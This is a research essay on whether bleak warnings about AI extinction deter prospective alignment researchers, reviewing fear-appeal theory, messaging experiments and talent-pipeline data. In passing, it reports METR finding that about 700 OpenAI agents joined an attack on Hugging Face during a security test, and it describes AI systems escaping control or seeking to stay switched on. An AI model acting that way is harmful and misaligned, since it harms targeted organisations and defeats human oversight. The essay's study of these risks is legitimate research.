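The numbers are differences in standard deviations. Writing about the risk made it feel closer by almost the same amount in both experiments, but clearly changed people's views on policy only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest this may be because people's opinions about science funding were more settled to begin with, but they didn't vary this in the experiments. In the science-funding experiment, the effects on views were close to zero among people who already knew the topic.

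Feeling close to a risk resembles susceptibility, so these results suggest that an AI system can raise perceived threat with fairly little effort. They give less reason to expect it to recruit alignment researchers, who have usually thought a lot about AI and probably resemble the people with settled opinions. Some participants also got absorbed in their own troubles and lost sight of the policy question, and one called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The researchers asked for opinions right after the task and did not record behaviour.

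### Messages about acting together

Messages that stress what groups can achieve have done better than fear on some outcomes. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently successful message stressed both collective efficacy and the emotional benefits of climate action, and increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. According to a Stanford summary (2026), messages that relied on guilt and anger were less effective on average.

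This message combined two ingredients, so its success can't be credited to collective efficacy alone. It also concerned activities such as raising public awareness, which people can do in their spare time. In the 63-country experiment, an exercise showing successful climate movements increased belief in climate change and support for policies among some groups, but it didn't increase tree planting and had no reliable effect on Cutler and colleagues' clicking task. Believing that a movement can succeed may increase people's support for it more than the effort they put into it.

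In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025) also compared 17 exercises, with 7,624 participants. Exercises that made climate change socially relevant were the best at getting people to share news articles. Telling people the size of their own carbon footprint, a common campaign technique, did not motivate them. This may be because a footprint shows people how small their share of the problem is, though the researchers didn't test this.

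Figures on the impact of individual choices can also draw people away from collective work. In *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, teaching people which personal choices reduce emissions most made them less committed to collective action such as voting and protesting. The researchers gave no figures for collective action because nobody had reliable ones, and they thought such figures might have weakened or reversed the effect. Alignment recruiters also lack reliable figures when they compete for a student's attention with a charity that can say what it costs to save a life.

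Survey answers about climate change are also a poor guide to how many people will do sustained work on it. Participants in the 63 countries rated their belief in climate change at about 86 out of 100 on average. Yet *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* cites an estimate that fewer than 0.01% of people take part in grassroots climate advocacy or activism. The paper lists doubt about one person's impact and paralysis caused by fear as separate obstacles, alongside ordinary ones such as lack of time.

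### One chance in 100,000, or 80,000 lives

People who recruit for alignment research answer the worry that one person barely counts by multiplying the number of lives at stake by the probability that she saves them. Suppose a student thinks the field can cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, from 10% to 9%, and that she would supply a thousandth of the work. She would then lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, she would save 80,000 lives in expectation, although in 99,999 cases out of 100,000 she would save nobody.

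Her response efficacy, as a threat model would measure it, is tiny. The field removes a tenth of the danger and she does a thousandth of that work, so she removes 0.01% of the danger. By contrast, suppose that a driver has a 1 in 10 million chance of dying on a short trip and that wearing a seat belt halves that chance.

| | Seat belt on one trip | One person's alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the danger | 1 in 10 million | 10% |
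| Share of the danger that the action removes | 50% | 0.01% |
| Reduction in one's own chance of dying | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected lives saved | 0.00000005 | 80,000 |

In the EPPM, the driver has high efficacy and no reason to control her fear. The student faces a far greater threat with almost no efficacy, so the model predicts that she will avoid the subject. Yet her action has more than a trillion times the expected value of the driver's.

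The 1975 version of PMT differs from the expected-value calculation only in how it measures severity. It multiplies severity, vulnerability and response efficacy. With severity at its maximum of 1, the student's motivation is 1 × 0.1 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100,000, which is the same as the probability in the expected-value calculation. But severity in PMT is a rating with a top score, which one's own death nearly reaches, while in the expected-value calculation severity is 8 billion deaths. Someone filling in Witte's questionnaire can't say that human extinction is 8 billion times as bad as a single death, because the scale stops at 7.

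The calculation also depends on caring about strangers. American regulators value small reductions in the risk of death at a little over $10 million per death prevented, so lowering the student's own risk by 1 in 100,000 is worth little more than $100 to her. Khoriaty gave up roughly $130,000 a year for his fellowship. Self-protection, the motive PMT was built on, can't justify that choice on these numbers.

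The sum rests on uncertain assumptions. A thousandth is the student's average share of the work, but the field might have managed nearly as well without her, particularly if she took a post that an equally good applicant would have filled. The one percentage point is a guess, and she might do harm, for example by making AI systems more useful and so speeding up their development. If she thinks her work has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, the 80,000 expected lives saved fall to 16,000. At 50% each, they fall to zero. The result therefore still depends on whether alignment research works, which experts disagree about.

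Most people don't seem to think this way spontaneously. In a 1997 paper on psychophysical numbing, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people placed more value on saving 4,500 refugees when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. Participants responded to the proportion of the problem solved, as PMT and the EPPM would suggest.

Encouraging people to calculate may not help either. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic reported in 2007 that putting people in a calculating frame of mind made them give less to a single named child and didn't make them give more when the need was described in statistics. These were small donations by people with no particular interest in such calculations, so they are a poor guide to how someone who enjoys estimating the probability of extinction would respond.

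Nobody appears to have run the more relevant experiment, which would test whether showing prospective alignment researchers the expected-value argument leads more of them to apply and stay. The mixed replies to Yudkowsky's 2022 post, which asked readers to value any improvement in the odds, cannot replace that experiment.

If people are persuaded by such calculations, we should see them stay committed even when they feel insignificant, but switch when they find a better use of their time. A recruiter who persuaded the student with an estimate of 80,000 expected lives saved could lose her the next month to someone who convinced her that AI policy work would save 90,000.

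## What have experiments on messages about AI risk found?

No experiment seems to have tested whether bleak messages about AI keep people out of alignment research. Such a test would need to frighten some prospective researchers, offer only some of them a credible remedy, and then record who turned away from the subject and who applied for the work. Existing experiments mostly test messages on the general public, and several of the people running them work for organisations that want the public to worry more about AI.

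### A fearful article and a hopeful one

The experiment closest to a test of the EPPM is in a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI or no article. All three articles explained that AI seemed to be advancing quickly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either in the hands of malicious people or by escaping human control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

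The fearful article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. On a scale from 1 (extremely low risk) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of people who read the fearful article chose 7, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was also highest among people who read the fearful article.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. These readers were also more likely to believe that regulation would work, which the student thinks partly explains the article's success. PMT would predict this, because in that model response efficacy motivates people even without fear.

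Readers of both the fearful and the hopeful article also said they were more likely than people who had read nothing to look for information about AI risks and talk about them in the next six months. The effects were small, but they count against the idea that a frightening article without a remedy makes the average reader avoid the subject, because a person in fear control should want to hear less about the danger.

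The survey is weaker evidence against the idea that such an article puts off prospective alignment researchers. It concerned regulation, which most people already see as a way to deal with dangerous products, so readers of the fearful article may have had a remedy in mind. Someone deciding whether to spend a career on alignment has to believe in a much less familiar remedy. It is also easy to say that one will read more about a subject.

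The student acknowledged that the study tested too many things without robust hypotheses and that choosing the statistical analysis had been difficult. The study used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the texts could explain the results. Readers found the fearful article less credible, for example. People who reported feeling afraid were more likely to support a pause, but people who already worried about AI would probably report both fear and support for a pause. No article played down the danger while describing a remedy, so the experiment can't show whether a remedy matters more to frightened people than to calm ones.

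### Raising the sense of danger

The largest experiments address a different complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content.

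The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the standard deviation was about 1.2, which is typical of such scales, both effects are a little above d = 0.2. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that the headlines reduced concern about present harms.

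Participants also rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, which roughly correspond to susceptibility and severity. They thought existential risks less likely than immediate harms but rated their impact about the same. It is odd that people would think human extinction no more significant than biased algorithms or misinformation. They may have had something milder in mind, or the scale may have been too short to show the difference, as Witte found when she asked students how serious AIDS was.

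Most participants thought a catastrophe comparatively unlikely, so few of them would have had much fear to control. An experiment on such people can show how to alarm the public, but it provides little evidence about how an already frightened student will respond to a bleak talk. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three experiments, including whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development and how they felt about AI. They did not ask about efficacy, avoidance or careers.

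Earlier studies surveyed the public before most people had thought about the subject. In late 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns for awareness of extinction risks, began showing people news articles and videos about AI and asking them the same questions before and after. In its first study, 500 American and Dutch participants raised their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction within a century from 13.5% to 20.3%. The nonprofit repeated the study in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven media items.

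In that second study, a *Time* article by Yudkowsky raised the average estimate of the probability of extinction by 11 points, the most of any item. Another *Time* article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4 points. Average concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 1.3 points after each. Only 50 people read each item, so the difference between their effects on the estimate could be due to chance. If it is real, Yudkowsky's article made extinction seem more likely than the other article did without worrying people more.

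Neither study had a control group, and participants answered the same question before and after reading an alarming article, so they could guess what the researchers expected. The studies are also out of date. Before reading the article, only about 7% of participants in the first study and 12% in the second named AI when asked for three events that might cause human extinction, whereas few people a recruiter meets in late 2026 will find the idea new.

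Two other studies found similar increases. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute explainer about superintelligent AI, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a larger study, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI harm such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. All the stories increased concern, but those about one victim increased it more than those that used statistics to describe the size of the problem.

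Readers also found the stories about one victim more vivid, and this accounted for the difference in concern. The researchers also measured perceived control, which sounds close to efficacy, but it did not explain the stories' effect. In the climate experiment, the letters from 2050 were also meant to be vivid, but they did not make parents more afraid. Ward's stories, mostly taken from news reports, described harms to particular people, which may be easier to imagine than a changed planet. There are no news reports of human extinction to draw on, but the most compelling story was an invented one, about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed.

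### A talk at Harvard

People considering alignment research often hear the case for it in person, and one study surveyed the audience at such an event. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys before and after the event.

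Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median moved up by one range.

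Those who knew least about the subject moved most.

| How much they had already heard about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining participant had heard nothing. The experts' decline comes from two people, so it may mean nothing.

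The study had no control group, the speaker helped write the paper, and people who go to a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical even of people at Harvard. Only 13 of the 89 were students. A more serious problem for the conjecture is that 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. Most probably lacked time or interest, but anyone who found the talk too upsetting to keep thinking about would be among them.

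People answering the survey question also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so it measured how dangerous they thought AI would be if nobody intervened, not how hopeful they were that somebody could. One listener might have left with a higher estimate of the risk and more hope that governments would prevent it. Another might have accepted Soares's argument and concluded that alignment research was a waste of time, since MIRI itself now puts more hope in halting AI development. Under the EPPM, these two people would behave very differently, though they would have given the same answers.

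### Does talk of extinction fail to mobilise people?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public and that more of them could be counterproductive. Their explanation resembles the conjecture about alignment researchers, as they cite research suggesting that people defend themselves against reminders of their own death by avoiding, playing down or rejecting the message. They also say that people underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

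An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition. On average, messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction ranked last.

This shows that Americans found these three messages about extinction less compelling than the others. It doesn't show that the extinction messages failed, because something always comes last in a ranking. Suppose 3% of people would sign a petition without seeing any message, 8% after a message about jobs and 5% after one about extinction. The extinction message would come last even though it raised signatures by two-thirds. It would also come last if it cut signatures to 1%. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would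 have had to count signatures and include a group that saw no message.

Trippenbach and colleagues base their claim about the past on other evidence. Polls show that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%, and Google searches for "AI extinction" have stayed rare despite well-publicised warnings. But nobody knows what the polls would have shown without the warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are a limited guide to public interest and that they have no direct experimental evidence of the psychological mechanisms in the case of AI.

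They also work in advocacy. Two are from the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation, and the others are from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take extinction seriously and hope that rules prompted by everyday harms will also reduce catastrophic risks, so they have no obvious reason to play down extinction as a message. But they have a campaign strategy to justify, and their ranking is best read as market research for it.

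They note that warnings of mortal danger moved people who already work on AI safety to act, and suggest that such people may be unusually able to engage with such warnings. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how many equally capable people the same warnings put off. The youngest group in their survey, aged 18 to 24, ranked extinction fourth of the six themes, while most other groups ranked it last or second to last. This may hint that students are more receptive, or it may be chance.

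Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports on focus groups held in the summer of 2026, in which participants turned dials to show their reactions as they listened to messages. In the first round, participants supported six policy proposals whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Engagious had tried to make them worry by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

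Between the two rounds, the full extent of the Hugging Face incident became public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company in July during a security test. Engagious also changed its script for the second round. Because it did not randomly assign people to different scripts, and news about AI was changing too, comparing the two rounds can't isolate the effect of the new wording.

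The conservatives in the first round may have thought that executives stood to gain by exaggerating their products' power. Students who hear about extinction from people offering them jobs also have some reason to be wary.

### Experts who read the arguments

Most of the people in these studies could not do alignment research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts, most of whom could, so its participants are the closest in this research to prospective alignment researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, and about 9% already worked on AI safety.

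Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly. They then read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the statements again. The first text, by Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook, summarised the case for worrying about alignment. The second was an older essay by Bill Joy about the dangers of new technologies. The third, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction.

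The experts became slightly more concerned, but the change was not statistically significant, and Aschenbrenner's scenario moved them about as little as the *WIRED* article. Field suggests that people may have been defensive. The experiment was too small to show much either way, since only 87 participants got past the reading, about 22 for each text. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least d = 0.84, about three times the average effect of fear appeals. Field also measured opinions beforehand, which improves the odds somewhat, but the experiment would probably still have missed a typical effect.

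Many of the experts already doubted the danger before they read anything. About 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 42% agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Witte would expect such people to ignore a warning rather than defend themselves against it. One reader complained that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, a common objection to forecasts like Aschenbrenner's that people can raise without being afraid.

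Field offers another explanation, that sceptics don't know the arguments. Of the experts asked about instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew it better were slightly less likely to think that people overstated the risks (correlation −0.23). But scepticism may be the cause of the unfamiliarity, since people who think a danger is imaginary rarely read about it. People who avoid the subject out of fear wouldn't read about it either, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't show whether someone is avoiding the subject or isn't interested in it.

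Twenty-four experts dropped out before the final part of the survey. If more of them quit while reading Aschenbrenner than while reading *WIRED*, that would be a crude sign of avoidance that doesn't depend on people admitting to it. The comparison would mean little with so few participants, but larger experiments could make it without extra effort.

On this evidence, a single article probably won't attract or put off many established researchers. Newcomers at Harvard were easier to influence. Prospective alignment researchers include both groups, and a professor with a settled opinion may need a quite different message from an undergraduate who has just discovered the subject.

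### What the experiments left out

None of these studies appears to have varied threat and efficacy independently, measured defensive avoidance, or asked participants whether they would consider working on AI risk. The Oxford student came closest to varying the two independently, by adding hope to some articles but not others, and closest to measuring defensive avoidance, by asking whether people intended to read more.

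*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked people about losing control of AI and the effectiveness of safety testing, which are close to perceived threat and response efficacy. But it tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, so its briefing packets varied in wording, not in how frightening they were. There seems to be no 2026 experiment that varies perceived threat and response efficacy independently.

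Several of the studies show that a message can raise perceived threat, at least for a few minutes. None found that a frightening message made people less willing to engage, but their designs were unlikely to detect such an effect. Asking people how concerned they are after they read an article misses those who close the survey halfway through. It also can't distinguish newly motivated people from frightened, hopeless ones, because both would report concern.

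### How large a proper test would have to be

A proper test would use the usual four groups, which would see either a frightening or a milder message, with or without an effective response to the threat. It would mainly test whether the frightening message works better when it includes such a response. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis of health messages, fear appeals had an effect size of 0.43 with an efficacy statement and 0.21 without one. If the same holds for alignment research, an experiment would have to detect a difference of 0.22 between the two effects.

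Suppose there are *n* people in each group, and measure everything in standard deviations. Each group's average then has a variance of 1/*n*. The gap is a difference between two differences, so estimating it uses all four averages, and the variance of the estimate is 4/*n*. Its standard error is the square root of that, 2/√*n*. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach significance, and the other 0.84 raise the chance of getting there from 50% to 80%. So:

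0.22 = 2.8 × 2/√*n*

This gives √*n* ≈ 25.5, so *n* ≈ 650 people per group, or about 2,600 in all. The Oxford experiment had about 300 people in each group. If it had used this design, it would have had roughly an even chance of detecting the gap.

Other questions need different numbers.

| What the experimenter wants to detect | Groups | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remedy raising the effect of fear from 0.21 to 0.43 | 4 | 650 | 2,600 |
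| The same, with interest also measured beforehand | 4 | 330 | 1,320 |
| A frightening message without a remedy lowering interest by 0.2 | 2 | 390 | 780 |
| The same message cutting the share who enter the field from 2.3% to 1.4% | 2 | 3,600 | 7,200 |

The second row assumes that people's interest before the message correlates at 0.7 with their interest afterwards, which lets the experimenter adjust for much of the variation between people. But asking people about their interest in alignment research before the message may change how they read it.

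The third row is a test of backfire, which needs fewer participants because it has only two groups. The last row concerns the same fall, measured by whether people enter the field, and uses the percentages from the earlier bell-curve example. Detecting it would take more than nine times as many people as detecting the fall in stated interest, because so few people enter the field that even a large proportional change involves few of them.

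It is easy to recruit 2,600 members of the public, since each of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had at least 3,000, but much harder to recruit that many people who could do alignment research. About 8% of the experts Field emailed reached the final part of the survey. At that rate, an experimenter would have to email more than 32,000 AI researchers to get 2,600 usable answers, and the people who replied would tend to be those willing to think about the subject.

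Alignment training programmes have a ready supply of interested people in their applicants, but even a large sample of applicants cannot show whether bleak messages deter people from applying, because they have already decided to apply. A programme could randomise the messages it sends to applicants and learn whether a bleak one makes them withdraw, but it would learn nothing about the students who read its website and left without applying.

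## Do pessimistic newcomers stay away from alignment research?

Training programmes count their applicants, and surveys of the field mostly reach people who work in it or are trying to. These sources give us fairly good data on how many people want to work on AI safety and what they find difficult. We know much less about capable people who heard the warnings, thought the research was hopeless and did something else.

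### What the models predict

Newcomers who think the danger is grave and the research hopeless should be less likely to enter the field than those who are equally worried but think the research can work. PMT and the EPPM both predict this, but so does common sense. To find out whether fear matters, we would have to compare the first group with people who think the research is equally hopeless but are less afraid.

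Suppose two mathematicians both think alignment research has almost no chance of working, but one puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and the other at 50%. If hopelessness is the only thing keeping them out of the field, the more worried one should be at least as likely to enter it, because the research would matter more if she is wrong about its chances. If fear makes her avoid the subject, she should be less likely to enter the field and should read and talk about AI risk less.

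| | Discouraged only | Avoiding the subject out of fear |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering, against equally worried people who think the research can work | Lower | Lower |
| Chance of entering, against equally hopeless people who worry less | The same or higher | Lower |
| Attention to AI risk | Depends on whether reading could change her plans | Falls as she becomes more frightened |
| After a promising alignment result | More interested | More interested, if she hears about it |

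A successful result should bring both kinds of people back. In the EPPM, the result raises response efficacy, which moves a frightened person from fear control to danger control. But someone who has muted every account that mentions AI risk may not hear about it for months, so avoidant people should return later than the others, perhaps when a friend brings the subject up.

No survey seems to have measured newcomers' fear and hopelessness separately and then recorded who entered the field. The existing evidence mostly concerns the first row, where the two explanations agree.

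### Telling avoidance from judgement

Someone who turns away from alignment research might start to think the danger is smaller, stop reading about it, or work on it another way. Each of these can be a reasoned response, but the first two can also be defensive.

When someone lowers their estimate of the danger, we should ask what they have learned since the earlier estimate. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes two researchers who became much less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

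Garriga-Alonso gave reasons that other people can check. He thinks language models pick up a good understanding of human values from their training text. He also thinks that progress has been smooth and that no new model will give its owner a decisive advantage, so researchers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, replied in effect that the test has not come yet, since current models are not really superhuman and the field is still "on easy mode".

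Garriga-Alonso may be wrong, but he isn't in denial. A clearer sign of denial would be lowering one's estimate of the risk after a frightening talk, without any new argument. Clever people can always find an argument, so it also helps to ask what would make them worried again. Garriga-Alonso's reasoning implies that he should become more concerned if one company's model suddenly pulled far ahead of the rest. Someone who can't name such an event, or doesn't want to discuss it, is more likely to be in denial.

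Someone's decision to stop reading about alignment is harder to interpret. A programmer who has decided against alignment research has little use for the latest papers, and a working researcher may mute alarming posts so that she can concentrate. Looking at what else the person avoids can help distinguish fear from lost interest. Someone who has merely lost interest won't mind a friend bringing up AI risk and might enjoy good news about it, but someone who is frightened may change the subject and avoid even the good news because it reminds her of the danger.

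Moving to AI policy, as MIRI did in 2024, or to advocacy or donating still counts as danger control, as long as the person thinks it could reduce the risk.

Some moves fit none of these descriptions. In the discussion of Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), someone who had helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020 described the participant they had most clearly influenced. This person was uninterested in AI safety at first but decided to work on it after their conversations. A few months later, they left a job outside machine learning to work on AI capabilities at OpenAI. The recruiter had persuaded them that AI was important, but apparently not of what to do about it. This would not count as fear control under either the EPPM or PMT.

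A single habit is not enough to show that someone is avoiding alignment research out of fear, unless such avoidance is very common or the habit is a very reliable sign of it. Suppose, using invented percentages, that fear drives away one in ten of the people who decide against alignment research, and that 60% of those driven away by fear mute accounts about AI risk, while 15% of the others mute them for ordinary reasons. Only 31% of the people who mute the accounts would then be avoiding the subject out of fear. Among people who also showed a second, independent and equally reliable sign, the figure would rise to 64%.

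### Many more applicants than places

MATS, one of the best-known training programmes in AI safety, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. Its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*, and the cohort described in MATS's *Summer 2026* had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Applications have grown faster than places. According to the discussion of Kidd's post, MATS accepted 33% of applicants for summer 2022 and 4.3% for summer 2025, or about 7% if we count only people who completed every stage.

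These figures imply about 94 applicants in 2022. If the 2025 rate still held in summer 2026, about 2,800 people applied for that cohort. Kidd, who helps run MATS, estimated that its applications were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and the number of working researchers by a factor of 1.25. At those rates, applications would grow almost sixfold in three years, while the number of researchers would almost double.

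Other programmes are just as competitive. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations had published about hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete such fellowships in 2026. The acceptance rates make entry look harder than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 4.3% chance at each of ten programmes would have a 36% chance of at least one place. In practice, her results would be correlated, so her real chance would be lower.

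Applications rose during years when warnings of extinction became more public, so fear plainly hasn't driven everyone away. But nobody knows how many people would have applied without the warnings. If applications would otherwise have grown 2.2-fold in a year instead of 1.8-fold, the warnings would have reduced that year's applications by 18%, even though the total still rose sharply. The warnings may equally have caused most of the growth.

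While programmes are this full, losing some applicants may also do less harm than it seems. Suppose MATS would take the best 4.3% of applicants if pessimism deterred no one, but pessimism keeps away a fifth of potential applicants regardless of ability. MATS would still fill every place by taking the top 5.4% of those who do apply, and the average fellow would be only slightly weaker.

This calculation assumes that selectors can identify the best applicants. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, even good assessment methods correlate only moderately with later performance, and several fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. The calculation also assumes that the people who stay away are no better than the rest. Pessimism would matter much more among experienced researchers, because the field is short of them and may have nobody to replace a professor who gives up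 on alignment.

### The field has grown, and policy has grown faster

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 non-technical ones, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures are intuitive guesses based on each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work. A reader pointed out that every revision had raised the figures for earlier years and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50–100%.

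Non-technical work, which includes policy and advocacy, grew fivefold while technical work doubled. This pattern would fit people losing hope in alignment research and moving into policy, but governments also created new institutions over the same period. The analysis counts 50 people at the European AI Office and 25 in governance at the UK's AI Security Institute, both founded after 2022. Together, these 75 people account for about a fifth of the increase. More funding, more public interest and better counting could explain much of the rest.

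Figures on persistence are more encouraging but less representative. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If that is right, at most a fifth left because they lost hope, and some of that fifth must have left for other reasons. Another summary, covering several programmes, also gives a figure of about 80%, though its author warns that it may be unreliable.

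An 80% placement rate can't hold for all fellows. If 1,600 of 2,000 fellows found work in AI safety in 2026, the field would gain more people in a year than the 1,100 who worked in it in 2025. Some people complete more than one fellowship, and the 1,100 may be an undercount, but many fellows will probably not find a job soon after they finish. Counting those fellows as discouraged by the danger would overestimate the effect of pessimism.

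### What newcomers say holds them back

The survey *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel* covers 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, of whom 20 hoped to work in AI safety and 17 already did. Its author interviewed 35 people, grouped the difficulties they described into 15 barriers, and asked respondents to rate each from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). These are some of the answers from people in the two largest career streams:

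| Barrier | Technical work (21 people) | Governance and policy (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of mentorship | 3.30 | 2.62 |
| Lack of well-paid local jobs | 2.81 | 3.46 |
| Not knowing how much they need to learn | 2.55 | 3.08 |
| Lack of good feedback on their work | 2.50 | 1.23 |
| Financial limitations | 1.90 | 2.92 |

None of the 15 barriers is doubt that the research will work (low response efficacy). The list came from open interviews, so this doubt was probably not a common complaint. But the interviewees had stayed interested in the field, and people who think alignment research is hopeless have no reason to describe the barriers to joining it.

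The survey answers give more support to low self-efficacy. About 83% of respondents had at least sometimes felt low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure while pursuing an AI safety career, and 26 of the 36 who answered had at least sometimes felt lonely or disconnected. But these people had not left. The survey also has no comparison group, and people trying to enter any small, competitive field might give similar answers. The sample is tiny, and the response rate is unpublished.

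Older interviews point the same way. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers, of whom only 39% had heard of AI alignment. Some of them thought it important and planned to work on it, while others felt unqualified. Not having heard of alignment is enough to explain why the remaining 61% weren't working on it, though that explanation would be much weaker in 2026.

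Newcomers are right that there are few places for beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* looked at 69 advertised roles at eight AI safety organisations and found far more with senior titles than marked as entry-level. Only 11 of the advertisements stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median of those minimums was four years. Organisations also fill posts through personal contacts, so the advertisements don't cover every post.

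The shortage of mentors seems inconsistent with MATS's figures, since the programme went from more than four fellows per mentor in 2022 to 1.2 in 2026. According to the discussion of Kidd's post, MATS accepted only 27% of the mentors who applied to its winter 2026 programme. Mentoring a fellow for ten weeks is a much smaller commitment than supervising an employee for years, so newcomers may find a mentor for the summer but nobody to hire them afterwards.

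### What a change of career costs

PMT would count lost pay and wasted effort as response costs, and for many people these are large. Applying to MATS takes only an hour or two, but attending can mean a pay cut. MATS (2026) advertised a stipend of $5,000 a month for its ten-week autumn programme, plus housing, meals and travel. A software engineer on $200,000 a year would give up about $16,700 a month, with no guarantee of a job afterwards.

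*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* (2025) argues that what is best for the field can be bad for individuals. Suppose 20 people each give up $40,000 in pay to prepare for one post. The field gets the best of the 20, and the other 19 lose $760,000 between them. The winner also adds only the difference between her work and what the runner-up would have done. The advice to switch careers could therefore be bad for most of the people who follow it, though nobody has the data on success rates that would settle this.

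Someone who works this out and declines is weighing what they would have to give up, and may not be afraid. People with families and established careers would give up more than students. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience called entering the field the most complicated career change they had made. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) mentions a career mentor who was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need for an income. A head count would not distinguish that mentor from someone who left in despair.

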